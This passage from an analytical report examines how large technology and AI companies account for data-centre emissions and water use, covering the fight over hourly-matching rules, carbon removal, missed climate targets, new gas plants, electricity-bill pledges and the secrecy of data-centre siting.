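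The choice of method greatly changes the companies' totals. Microsoft reported 21.1 million tonnes across all three scopes, but the total would be 30.4 million with location-based accounting for electricity. Google's would rise from 18.8 million to 31.2 million. In *Not greenwashing, but still…*, Thomas Le Goff (2025) made the same substitution for the previous year's reports and concluded that the companies were following the rules, but that the rules let them give the public a best-case picture and leave the less flattering numbers to appendices.

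Even the larger totals are probably too low. The NewClimate Institute (2026), a German climate research group, found that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also use certificates to lower the reported emissions of their supply chains. The current guidelines call for location-based figures for these emissions, and the institute called the use of certificates "common malpractice". Making chips takes a lot of electricity, and the institute attributes about half of the big technology companies' emissions to suppliers' manufacturing.

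### Whether certificates add clean power

A purchase is "additional" if it causes clean generation that would not otherwise have existed. Certificates from a ten-year-old wind farm are unlikely to qualify, because the farm has already incurred most of its costs and will keep selling electricity whether or not anyone buys the certificates.

Microsoft stopped using such certificates in February 2025. Its fact sheet describes them as certificates bought apart from the power, on short contracts, with delivery completed within two years. Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose from 0.26 million to 2.71 million tonnes in a year. Its location-based emissions rose by 2.1 million tonnes over the same period, so growth in electricity use alone can't explain the whole increase, even if none of the new electricity had been clean. In *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), Microsoft said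 it expected the change to bring "more long-term sustainability benefits".

Microsoft's decision to give up the certificates is better evidence of good faith than most of what companies say about carbon, because it made the company's headline figure much worse and the accounting rules didn't require it. Critics had long called the purchases greenwashing, according to another S&P Global analysis (2026), so outside pressure probably contributed. But giving up certificates doesn't itself reduce emissions, and it helps the climate only if the company puts the money into clean plants that would otherwise not get built.

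Long-term contracts are the better way to get new plants built. In a power purchase agreement, a company agrees years ahead to buy a project's output at a set price, and the developer can borrow against the promised income to build the plant. Microsoft has signed agreements for 40 gigawatts in 26 countries, of which 19 gigawatts are running, according to Quartz (2026). Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, according to its *2026 Environmental Report*. If those projects ran at 30% of capacity on average, they would generate about 32 TWh a year, nearly three-quarters of what Google used in 2025. The true figure will be lower, because the 12 gigawatts include some storage, which doesn't generate electricity.

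Resources' *Is Accuracy the Right Criterion for Updating Greenhouse Gas Accounting Standards* reports an estimate by the Clean Energy Buyers Association that corporate customers drove as much as 41% of US investment in renewable energy between 2014 and 2024. The association represents those customers, so it has an interest in a high number, and some of the renewable plants would have found other buyers. Still, even a much smaller share would be a large contribution.

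Some certificate sellers try to meet the objection. *Making RECs Matter Again* (Simmons, 2026) describes Ever.green, which selects projects on dirty grids where new clean power displaces the most fossil fuel. Simmons wrote it for WattTime, a nonprofit that works with Ever.green. It also reports record issuance of international certificates in 2025, which shows strong demand for certificates but not that the demand leads to new plants.

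### The fight over hourly matching

Nearly all companies follow the accounting rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), which the World Business Council for Sustainable Development and the World Resources Institute, both nonprofits, run together. In October 2025, the GHG Protocol opened a consultation on the first major revision of its Scope 2 guidance in a decade. Under the proposal, companies could claim clean power in their market-based figures only if it was generated in the same hour they used electricity, on a grid that could deliver it to them.

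The technology companies had been trying to influence the revision for years. Amazon, Meta and Google funded and lobbied the GHG Protocol and financed research that supported their positions, according to a Financial Times investigation that ran in The Irish Times as *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (2024). But the NewClimate Institute (2024) described two camps, one around hourly matching, which Google supported, and one called the Emissions First Partnership, which Amazon and Meta championed. By May 2026, Microsoft was also backing stricter matching and Salesforce had sided with Amazon and Meta, according to Carrilho's *Big Tech Divides Over Proposed Changes to Clean Energy Accounting Rules* (2026).

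Amazon and Meta's side prefers what it calls impact accounting, which credits a company for the emissions its clean power prevents, wherever the plant is. In its simplest form, the example data centre could pay for 0.5 TWh of solar on a coal-heavy grid that emits 800 kilograms per MWh. That would prevent 400,000 tonnes of emissions, as much as the data centre causes, with half the clean power that annual matching requires. Supporters argue that this directs money to the grids where it does the most good. The environmental group NRDC, in *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting*, calls the approach offsetting and warns that companies could claim success without delivering it.

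The weakness of impact accounting is that the credit is real only if the solar farm would not have been built anyway. Hourly matching has the same problem, since a company could meet an hourly rule with power from old hydroelectric dams. Michael Gillenwater, who runs the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute and sits on one of the GHG Protocol's working groups, criticised companies for defending annual matching. But he also doubted that the new rules would expand clean capacity, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). WattTime, which favours giving credit for impact, filed a formal complaint about additionality in August 2026. WattTime (2026) quoted the GHG Protocol's own aim that reported reductions should "approximate actual changes occurring on the grids".

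The companies' positions also fit their interests. If hourly matching covered 60% of Meta's electricity, as in the example, its market-based figure for 2024 would have been about 2.4 million tonnes instead of 1,358 tonnes. Google has pursued hourly matching since 2020 and has more of the contracts and data it requires. Microsoft had already accepted a higher figure by giving up short-term certificates.

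In April 2026 more than 60 companies, including Amazon and Apple, asked the GHG Protocol to make some of the changes optional. Not all of them had a data-centre business to protect. Patagonia, the clothing company, said that matching by hour and place might not be feasible for itself or its suppliers and would discourage investment in renewable energy. Henry Richardson of WattTime, which also signed, argued that the extra accounting would burden small companies much more than large ones. On the other side, Matthew Brander of the University of Edinburgh, a former member of the working group, said that the existing rules let companies claim electricity they could not physically have used.

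Only 22% of commenters and 12% of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents' main objections were that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that it would be hard to administer and audit, and that it should be optional. Nonprofits and academics split about evenly. Anyone could respond, so the percentages reflect who chose to comment as well as the rule's likely effects.

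When the GHG Protocol published the results on July 29, 2026, it said it would revise the draft and consider offering several reporting approaches. It is also merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It has scheduled another consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard for the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Bloomberg had reported in April that new rules could take effect as soon as 2027, but annual matching will now last until at least the end of 2028, while companies continue to build data centres rapidly.

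The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now, but it will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). In 2025, Google began using certificates that record the hour of generation on its own initiative. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, November 2026) describes the company's plans to expand them.

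### Carbon removal and offsets

Certificates apply only to electricity. For emissions from concrete, chips, diesel and travel, companies can buy offsets, each of which represents a tonne of CO2 that someone else avoided emitting or took out of the air. Carbon removal offsets, a stricter kind, cover only CO2 taken out of the air, whether by growing forests, spreading crushed rock that reacts with CO2 or filtering air with machines.

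Microsoft added 29 carbon removal projects to its portfolio in 2025 and expects them to remove more than 45 million tonnes over the next three decades, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is 1.5 million tonnes a year, or 7% of the 21.1 million tonnes Microsoft reported emitting in its 2025 financial year. Microsoft already had other projects under contract, so its whole portfolio covers a larger share.

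Meta's purchases include 676,000 forest credits from the forestry firm EFM for delivery through 2035, according to a company announcement listed by Meta. One credit normally represents one tonne of emissions, so the deal equals about six weeks of Meta's location-based electricity emissions in 2024. Amazon is also involved in selling credits. ESG Post's *Amazon reports emissions rise despite carbon efficiency gains* reported that the Climate Pledge, a net-zero initiative Amazon co-founded, has launched a carbon credit service.

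If it works, removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, which certificates from an old wind farm don't do. Early buyers also pay for methods that are still too expensive for anyone else, and Microsoft makes small purchases of the newest ones partly to find out whether they can grow. But a data centre's emissions enter the air now, while the removals happen over decades, and a forest that stores the carbon can burn down. The GHG Protocol advises companies that want to report such actions early to list them separately and not subtract them from emissions. Readers could then see both 21 million tonnes emitted and 1.5 million removed, instead of only a net 19.5 million.

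### Replenishing water

In water accounts, withdrawal is all the water a company takes from rivers, wells or the public supply. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates in cooling. In 2025 Google withdrew 14.7 billion gallons, discharged 3.8 billion and consumed 10.9 billion.

Companies pay for water replenishment projects, such as repairing leaky pipes or restoring wetlands, and count the estimated gallons saved or returned against their own use. A company that replenishes more than it uses calls itself "water positive". Google and Amazon aim to reach that point by 2030.

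Replenishment percentages also depend on whether a company compares the water it replenishes with its consumption or its withdrawals. Google's projects replenished an estimated 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, which it reports as 78% of its freshwater consumption. This is 52% of its total withdrawals. Microsoft used the stricter comparison, reporting that it replenished more than 14 million cubic metres, slightly more than the 13.3 million it withdrew. Measured against its consumption of 8.2 million cubic metres, it could have reported about 170%.

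Google's water replenishment percentage rose from 18% in 2023 to 64% in 2024 and 78% in 2025. Its water consumption rose by 28% in 2024, according to Le Goff, and by another 34% in 2025. Google calls keeping replenishment in step with its growth "an increasingly complex task", according to ESG Dive.

Microsoft's water totals have also been hard to compare between years. Its previous report seemed to show consumption falling from almost 8 billion litres in 2023 to almost 6 billion in 2024, but Le Goff warned that the fall came from a new method of estimating. Microsoft has since applied one method to all years and added volumes it had missed. Its revised figures show that consumption rose 15% from 2023 to 2024, from 5.8 billion to 6.7 billion litres.

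A company that restores as much water as it uses worldwide can still leave a particular place with less. A tonne of CO2 removed in Iceland makes up for a tonne emitted in Arizona, but water restored in one river basin (the area of land that drains into the same river) doesn't replace water used in another. If a data centre evaporates a billion gallons a year in Phoenix and its owner restores 1.2 billion in Georgia, the owner can report 120% replenishment even though the Phoenix basin has a billion gallons less. Timing also matters, because a wetland that releases water in winter doesn't help a city that runs short in July.

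In Phoenix, for example, data centres account for about 3% of annual water consumption, and the nonprofit Ceres projects that their share could exceed 20% by 2031 (Kitson, 2026, *AI infrastructure consumes far more water than tech companies report*). Half of Microsoft's withdrawals came from areas under high or extremely high water stress. Google's 165 projects were spread over 97 watersheds, but their distribution matters less than whether each basin gets back as much water as Google's data centres take from it.

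Meta ties its goal more closely to local water stress. It promises to restore 200% of the water it consumes in regions of high water stress and 100% in regions of medium stress, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. Meta can't meet this goal by concentrating its projects where water is plentiful, but a region can contain more than one basin, so a project may not restore the basin Meta draws from.

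On June 3, 2026, Google pledged $500 million for local water and wastewater projects. *Google vows $500M for local water projects amid data center push* (Willson, 2026) described the pledge as an attempt to offset local opposition to data centres. The money supports Google's 2030 replenishment goal. Google had already asked for proposals for projects to help fund, including restoring wetlands, improving soil and reducing leaks. Kirsten James, who runs the water programme at Ceres, welcomed the pledge but asked how the projects would measurably protect supplies in water-stressed regions.

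The wastewater money may be worth more to a town than the gallons Google counts, because residents otherwise share the cost of expanding a system that a data centre has outgrown. The money would then benefit some of the people who bear the cost. The pledge doesn't require Google to build elsewhere or use less water.

None of these goals has to cover the water that power plants use. If Microsoft's indirect use were 12 times its direct consumption, the ratio Kitson gives for the United States, its 14 million cubic metres of replenishment would replace only about an eighth of its direct and indirect use combined.

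### Cooling with less water

Evaporation removes heat efficiently. Each litre that evaporates carries away roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, and the equipment needs little more than pumps and fans. A data centre can avoid evaporation by sealing its cooling water in a closed loop and using chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Chillers use the most electricity on hot days, when the grid is often under most strain.

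The effect on total water use depends on how much extra electricity the chillers need. Suppose the example data centre evaporates 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, Google's rate for the sites that run its language models, and that power plants use 3 litres per kilowatt-hour they generate. Switching to chillers would save 1.15 billion litres a year on site. If the switch raised electricity use by 10%, power plants would use 0.3 billion litres more, so total water use would fall by about 0.85 billion litres, but emissions would rise by 40,000 tonnes. If electricity use rose by more than about 38%, the switch would increase total water use.

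Using chillers to save water is usually a good tradeoff in a dry place with a clean grid, since wind and solar need almost no water, but a poor one where water is plentiful and the extra power comes from coal. A company that relies on its published figures may not distinguish these cases, because chillers cut the direct water use it reports, and if it buys certificates for the extra electricity, its market-based emissions don't rise.

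Public pressure is pushing in the same direction. Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* reports that Virginia's lawmakers moved in June 2026 to restrict the most water-intensive cooling methods. Aaron Bilyeu of the data-centre developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure told Axios that the public no longer accepts consuming water for cooling. Nvidia and Microsoft are promoting closed-loop cooling for new sites, but Kitson notes that replacing the cooling in an older data centre often costs too much. Many existing data centres will therefore probably keep evaporating water in their local basins.

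## Voluntary promises on climate and power bills

Between 2019 and 2021, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta promised to bring their net emissions to zero or below, Amazon by 2040 and the others by 2030. Enough time has passed to compare those promises with the results. In early 2026 AI companies made a second set of promises, mostly about other people's electricity bills, and outsiders can't yet tell how well the companies are keeping them.

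### The climate targets and their results

| Company | Target | Emissions in the latest year | What the company has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 58% above 2019 | Added a target per unit of electricity |
| Google | Net zero by 2030, after halving emissions from 2019 | 81% above 2019 | Stresses that the goals were "aspirational" and excludes some supply-chain emissions |
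| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 58% above 2020 | Has discussed dropping a related clean-power target |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030 | Supply chain 105% above 2021 | Is reconsidering the date |

Of the three companies with comparable totals, Google is furthest from its target. Its emissions have risen 81% since 2019, according to ESG Dive, so it would have to cut them by 72% in five years to reach its target of half the 2019 level. That would require a cut of about 23% a year, but its emissions rose 18% in 2025.

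Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, explains in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) that Google is building AI infrastructure faster than grids are getting cleaner, and that new clean plants wait a long time for a connection. Supply-chain emissions grew 25% in a year, partly because suppliers in Asia run on grids with little clean power. Brandt also writes that the goals were "intentionally aspirational" from the start. Webber, however, describes Google in 2020 as confident of reaching them. Google has a point about the goal of round-the-clock clean power, because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a moonshot when he announced it that year.

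The change in scope matters more than the wording. Google tracks its progress with an "ambition-based" footprint, which leaves out some supply-chain emissions and deducts some purchases that the GHG Protocol doesn't recognise. Brandt writes that efficiency and clean-energy purchases avoided 58 million tonnes in 2025, and that without them this footprint would have been five times larger. The footprint must therefore be about 14.5 million tonnes. Google's full reported total was 18.8 million tonnes, so the target excludes nearly a quarter of it.

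The 58 million tonnes is a generous estimate. Google's definition of avoided emissions includes the effect of actions taken "as part of normal operations", such as buying more efficient chips, which the company would do anyway to save money.

Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* puts its emissions at 12.9 million tonnes in its 2020 financial year and 20.3 million in 2025. (The previous section's total of 21.1 million is higher because this series counts suppliers' emissions by Microsoft's own criteria.) The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* points out that part of the latest rise isn't new pollution. Purchased electricity accounted for about 2.45 million of the 4.1 million tonnes added in 2025, and Microsoft had just stopped using the short-term certificates that had kept some of its electricity emissions out of the total.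 Without that 2.45 million, emissions would still be 38% above 2020.

Microsoft has kept its 2030 goal. Its *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) called the effort "a marathon, not a sprint", which is an odd way to describe a target with a fixed date five years away. The 2026 edition promises more willingness to refine strategies and adds that this "does not mean we are lowering our ambition". Between the two reports, Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that Microsoft was considering whether to delay or abandon a different 2030 target, which was to match its electricity use with clean energy purchases in every hour.

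Microsoft could meet its main goal even if its emissions don't fall, by buying carbon removal. If it still emitted 20 million tonnes in 2030, it would need to remove more than 20 million that year. The projects it added in 2025 will remove about 1.5 million a year on average. Jay Dietrich, who researches AI's sustainability at the Uptime Institute, told Webber that companies this big should have the money to become carbon neutral by buying renewable power and offsets. That may be true, but enough carbon removal would also have to be available to buy.

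Amazon emitted 80.8 million tonnes in 2025, up from 69.5 million in 2024. The total includes its delivery business, which also grew. Kara Hurst, Amazon's sustainability chief, expects emissions to keep rising for years (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*). In the company's report, she wrote of the need "to stay stubborn on our vision and flexible on the details" (quoted in Transport Topics, *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025*).

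In November 2026 Amazon changed one of those details, replacing its goal of matching its electricity use with renewable purchases, which by its own count it had met since 2023. The new goal, announced in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030* (Hurst, 2026), is to emit 65% less per unit of electricity than in 2019. Under such a target, total emissions from electricity fall only if electricity use grows less than 2.9-fold. Google's use grew 3.5-fold between 2019 and 2025, and a company with that growth could meet Amazon's target while its electricity emissions rose by more than a fifth.

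Amazon hasn't disclosed the 2019 starting point for its carbon-intensity target, according to *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how far it still has to go. Purchased electricity was only about 5% of Amazon's reported emissions last year. The target improves in one respect on annual matching, under which Amazon could match every megawatt-hour with certificates and still report rising emissions. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute told Clancy that the target continued a pattern of substantial investment combined with weak pledges.

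Meta's *2025 sustainability report executive summary* (2025) gives two interim targets for 2031. Emissions from Meta's own operations and purchased electricity should be 42% below their 2021 level, and supply-chain emissions should be no higher than in 2021. In 2025, supply-chain emissions were more than double their 2021 level. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's net emissions rose 45% in one year to 11.9 million tonnes, or 21.7 million with location-based accounting.

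Two Meta executives introduced those figures in November 2026 by writing that the company was "re-evaluating" its timelines, including the 2030 date. They said Meta had set its goals when it expected steady growth and falling clean-energy costs. None of the other three companies has publicly said it will reconsider a date.

Dietrich said that projecting electricity needs would have been hard in 2020, when the technology behind today's demand was only just arriving. But he added that by 2023 the companies "had a pretty good idea" that their numbers would grow quickly. The companies don't control the grid queues, but they largely choose how many data centres to build. None of their explanations treats building fewer, or building more slowly, as a way to meet the targets. The targets probably led the companies to buy more clean energy, but don't seem to have limited construction.

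### Whether the companies retreated quietly

Potasznik (2026), in *AI Greenwashing?*, sees a general pattern in records like these and calls it "Press Release Ethics", in which a company first reassures the public, then quietly backtracks to protect development and profit. Potasznik compares what Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Meta have published on minerals, energy, water and pollution with reports by journalists and researchers. Of the 17 verdicts, 15 are Press Release Ethics, one is "tendencies" towards it (Microsoft on water), and one is neutral (Microsoft on energy).

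Some of the cases are convincing. Amazon and Google both advertised parts made with 100% recycled rare earths. But Amazon's Kindle was at most 18% recycled material overall, and Google disclosed in a footnote near the end of its report that other materials made up most of the weight of its watch's magnets. Microsoft said a recycling company it had invested in was already transforming the industry, months before the company was due to start commercial operations in the US.

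Many other verdicts rest on one person's reading. The paper gives no rule for how much evidence a verdict requires, and no second reader classified the same documents, so it is unclear how often another researcher would agree. The test also does little to distinguish the companies, since it came back positive in 15 of 17 cases. Potasznik cut the analyses of Anthropic and xAI, the two companies least like the hyperscalers, for length.

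Several judgements don't follow from the evidence. Potasznik argues that Microsoft can't have matched its electricity with renewable energy because its emissions rose, but most of those emissions come from suppliers, and certificates let a company match its electricity even while its emissions rise. The verdict against OpenAI on water is based on multiplying Altman's per-query figure by 800 million users, which gives 68,000 gallons a day, roughly what 230 American households use. This suggests that ordinary queries use little water, though it doesn't show what else OpenAI uses water for. The section on Amazon gives two conflicting figures for the company's emissions, a tripling since 2019 and a 33% rise.

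The evidence that companies have retreated from their climate promises is stronger than the evidence that they did so quietly. All four hyperscalers published the figures that show them missing their targets, and Meta announced its second thoughts in the opening message of its report. Someone who checked only whether a company still had a 2030 goal would miss changes in definitions, such as Google's narrower definition of its footprint and Amazon's move to a per-unit measure.

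Counting a missed target as hypocrisy also favors companies that set no target. On a strict reading of the definition, Anthropic and OpenAI would score better than Google because they have no target to miss.

### The turn to gas

Since the companies set their targets, many data-centre developers have turned to natural gas. The Better Data Center Project counts 177 gigawatts of planned on-site gas plants, and expects renewables to supply less than 20% of the energy under the on-site plans by 2032. Utilities are also building about 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid, largely because of data centres. Developers will never build some of these plants, so the totals are a better guide to what the industry wants than to what it will emit.

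Several of the plants are for companies with climate targets. Webber reported that two new gas plants in Wisconsin would help power a Microsoft data centre, that three in Louisiana would help power one for Meta, and that each company was paying for solar power elsewhere in the same state. Google plans to buy power from a gas plant in Illinois whose operator would capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. According to a shareholder resolution listed by PRI, an investor network, as *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta*, Meta's demand had delayed the closure of a coal plant in Nebraska. Members of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee wrote to Meta that two other projects, Socrates and El Paso, would emit millions of tons of greenhouse gases every year.

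A gas plant takes about 30 years to recover its investment, so one that opens in 2028 must sell power until about 2058. That is 28 years after Google's and Microsoft's target dates and 18 years after Amazon's. Capturing the carbon or buying removals could reconcile the plants with the targets, at a price. Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Webber that data centres are the only reason anyone is building these plants.

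Anthropic has disclosed no climate target that using gas power would violate. It has contracted for about 15 gigawatts of computing, and the Better Data Center Project could match between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts of that to particular sites. The project estimates that gas will supply 87% of the power at those sites in 2028 and coal 11%, assuming that new demand gets no credit for wind and solar already on the grid. Gas plants on site will supply about a quarter of the capacity, a figure that doesn't depend on that assumption.

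The $3.4 billion purchase of engines covers 1.7 gigawatts. If the engines ran at 80% of capacity and emitted half a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, which is typical for such equipment, they would emit about 6 million tonnes a year, nearly half of Microsoft's total emissions in 2020. Anthropic says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar to its mix, but the only renewable commitments the project could find were in Norway and Canada. Worland (2026) noted in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that the company was saying little about the climate as it prepared to sell shares.

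Anthropic also rents computing capacity at the xAI site in Memphis whose turbines are in a permit dispute. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than four times the price of the engines. A tenant paying that much could ask for pollution controls or a faster move to grid power. Anthropic's February promise concerns electricity prices and doesn't commit the company to asking for either.

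The hyperscalers can point to record clean-energy purchases in 2024 and 2025. According to Brandt, Google contracted for eight times as much in 2025 as in 2019. Amazon has more than 40 gigawatts of carbon-free projects, Microsoft has contracts for 40 gigawatts, and Google has contracts for nearly 35. Microsoft is also paying to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Gas was available, so a company that didn't care about its climate targets would have had little need to do this.

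The companies are also right about the obstacles. Projects wait years for permission to connect to the grid. The Trump administration cancelled permits for wind and solar projects, and Congress ended tax credits that many companies had counted on when they set their goals. In *Big tech was embracing clean energy*, Rich Powell of the Clean Energy Buyers Association said his group had lobbied for equal treatment of all technologies.

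Part of one country's planned on-site gas plants could generate as much electricity as the clean energy that the largest corporate buyers have contracted over fifteen years. The three companies' portfolios total about 115 gigawatts, including storage and projects still under construction. At 30% of capacity, a reasonable average for wind and solar, they would generate about 300 terawatt-hours a year. If developers built only a third of the 177 gigawatts of planned on-site gas and ran it at 60% of capacity, it would generate about 310 terawatt-hours. Not all of that gas is for these three companies, and their clean portfolios are spread over many countries.

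### Four promises about electricity bills

In January 2026 Microsoft announced its Community-First AI Infrastructure plan, and OpenAI followed with a Stargate Community plan, named after its data-centre building programme. Anthropic made its promise in February. On March 4 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic, signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at an event hosted by the White House.

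| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Microsoft, in the US | OpenAI, with a plan for each site | Anthropic, but not yet for leased capacity | Seven companies |
| Main promise | Ask for electricity rates that cover the full cost of serving it | Pay its own way, so that local prices don't rise | Pay for grid upgrades, bring new generation, cover price effects | Build, bring or buy new power, and pay for grid upgrades |
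| Measured against | The utility's costs | Not stated | Estimated prices without its demand | Not stated |
| Who checks | State utility commissions | Nobody named | Anthropic, with utilities and outside experts | Nobody named |

None of the four sets a penalty for breaking it.

Microsoft's promise is the most modest and the easiest to check. The company said it would ask utilities and the state commissions that regulate them to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, but it didn't promise that prices would stay flat. Commissions already calculate what it costs to serve each class of customer and hold hearings where opponents can dispute the figures. Microsoft also said it wouldn't seek cuts in local property taxes and would use 40% less water per unit of computing by 2030.

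OpenAI's promise is broader and vaguer. Depending on the site, OpenAI may pay for new power plants, batteries or transmission lines, or cut its use when the grid is short of power. OpenAI rents most of its computing, so at many sites the utility's customer is the developer that built the data centre. A utility can bill only its customer, so OpenAI's promise helps households only if its contracts require developers to meet it.

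Anthropic's promise goes furthest, because it covers increases in the wholesale price of power as well as the cost of equipment. The amount owed is also the hardest to calculate, since nobody can observe what prices would have been without the company. Suppose one new data centre in a region would raise the price by $1 per megawatt-hour, two by $3 and three by $6, because each additional one requires a more expensive power plant to run. If three owners each pay for the increase their data centre would cause if it were the only new one, each pays for $1, and together they cover half of the $6 increase. If each instead pays for the increase its data centre adds to the other two, each pays for $3, and together they cover 150%. Both methods are defensible, but a company making its own estimate has a reason to prefer the first, which costs it less.

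The term "grid upgrades" is similarly open to interpretation. A substation beside a data centre was clearly built for it, but when ten data centres together require a new regional transmission line, each owner can say that its own project didn't need the line.

Unlike most of the other promises, the White House pledge addresses the risk that a utility spends hundreds of millions on lines and plants for a data centre that closes or never opens, then recovers the money from its other customers over decades. The signatories agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power built for them whether or not they use it. They also agreed to make their backup generators available when the grid is short of power. Whether this happens depends on the rates that each utility and state adopts.

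There is little evidence so far of whether the companies have kept these promises. By early December 2026, none of them appears to have published what it has paid or how much it has lowered anyone's bill. Microsoft's 2026 report describes the Community-First plan in general terms, as a way to "better align datacenter growth with community needs", but the report covers a year that ended before the plan existed. Brandt writes that Google structures its energy deals to cover the full cost of its power, but gives no figures. Anthropic's purchase of engines is the most concrete step, because it adds new power generation, as the company promised. Grid upgrades take years, so it may not be possible to test most of these clauses fairly before 2028.

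None of the promises limits carbon emissions. A company can meet "build, bring or buy" with a gas turbine as well as with a solar farm and batteries, and the turbine can usually be installed sooner and runs at night. Burning that gas could still raise households' bills, because on-site turbines compete for fuel with power stations and home heating. A large enough increase in demand would raise the price of gas for both, and none of the promises covers that cost.

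### Promising in order to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) why a company would pay costs that no law imposes. People who want regulation have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. If companies clean up enough on their own, the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies that expense, and the companies avoid stricter rules.

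The basic calculation is simple. Suppose a law would cost a company R. Its probability is p0 if the company does nothing and p1 if the company makes a pledge, which costs C. The pledge pays when

C < (p0 − p1) × R.

If a law would cost a company 100, a pledge that costs 20 is worth making when it lowers the chance of the law passing from 60% to 30%, because that saves 30 on average. The pledge isn't worth making if it lowers the chance only from 10% to 5%, which saves 5 on average.

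This fits the promises of 2026 well. Politicians of both parties were threatening to act on electricity bills, while the federal government was dismantling climate policy. Companies promised to pay for electricity costs but made no new climate promises. It fits the older targets less well, since no US climate law was close when Amazon made its pledge in 2019. But clean power was getting cheaper and the companies expected modest growth, so C looked small. Staff, customers and reputation could also have made up for a small p0.

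The same inequality applies when a company decides whether to keep a promise. Growth in AI has made the climate targets more expensive to meet, and the threat of climate regulation in the US has faded. If a law would cost a company 100, and breaking the promise would raise the law's probability only from 5% to 10%, keeping the promise saves an expected 5. The company would then spend 20 to keep it only for other reasons. The same calculation would apply to the promises on power bills if public anger moved on.

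Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also tested their idea on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where membership of conservation groups grew, which the researchers took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. They showed that self-regulation can leave the public better off than a law would, once the cost of lobbying for the law is counted. But in their theory, companies clean up first and the public then decides whether to lobby. Companies that promise to pay for future upgrades are asking the public to give up lobbying before it has received anything.

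When a group makes a promise, each member also has a reason to let the others pay for it, unless somebody checks. Suppose a law would cost each of seven companies 100, and together they can lower its probability by 30 percentage points if each pays 20. Each then gains an expected 30 for its 20. But if each company's conduct accounts for a seventh of the effect, a company that stops paying saves 20 and loses only about 4.

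The American chemical industry ran into this problem. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a few years later the industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of safety and pollution codes that every member had to adopt. The association didn't punish members who ignored the codes, and at first it didn't require outside audits. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic releases with those of other chemical companies. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and after joining they reduced their releases more slowly than non-members did.

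Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so the comparison can't establish that the programme slowed its members' reductions, and members may have had harder reductions to make. But the study found no sign that the programme sped them up. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, an industry's code attracts companies that want the reputation it brings but don't intend to do what it requires.

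Like Responsible Care, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge has no audits or sanctions. Its signatories include xAI, whose turbines in Memphis are among the industry's most criticised. But the pledge has seven members, compared with well over a hundred in Responsible Care, so each is easier to watch, and it covers costs that utilities already measure. The clauses most likely to be kept are those that a state commission writes into an electricity rate, because the utility then collects the money whether or not the company still wants to pay.

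## Lobbying and secrecy

A company that wants to avoid a law can make a promise, as the AI companies did over power bills. It can also lobby to change the law's text, or withhold facts that the law's supporters need. The difficulty of organising for regulation is central to Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, and secrecy adds to it, since neighbours can't organise against a data centre they haven't heard of.

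Contracts, consultation papers and court files document much of what companies have asked for, but researchers usually have to infer why the companies asked and how much they influenced the officials who decided.

### How a project stays hidden until the hearing

Secrecy often starts with the land purchase. A developer may buy a site through a shell company, a legal entity with an unfamiliar name that exists to sign contracts or hold property. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* quotes Neila Wilson, who directs data-centre engineering at Visa, as saying that once sellers know who is coming, "the price goes up exponentially". Suppose a field is worth $1 million as farmland and $5 million to a data-centre company. A seller who knew the buyer might hold out for $4 million, while one who didn't might accept $1.2 million. Secrecy would then save the company $2.8 million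 at the landowner's expense.

Before filing an application, the developer asks local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal the project. The developer then discusses zoning, permits, infrastructure and tax breaks with them in private. A University of Mary Washington study cited by Bisnow found that 25 of 31 local officials surveyed in Virginia had signed such agreements. The developer has often signed one with the technology company that will rent the building, so it can't name the company even after the project becomes public.

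Residents can still request documents under public records laws. These laws generally exempt trade secrets, so a city can refuse to disclose a company's water or power use by treating it as a trade secret.

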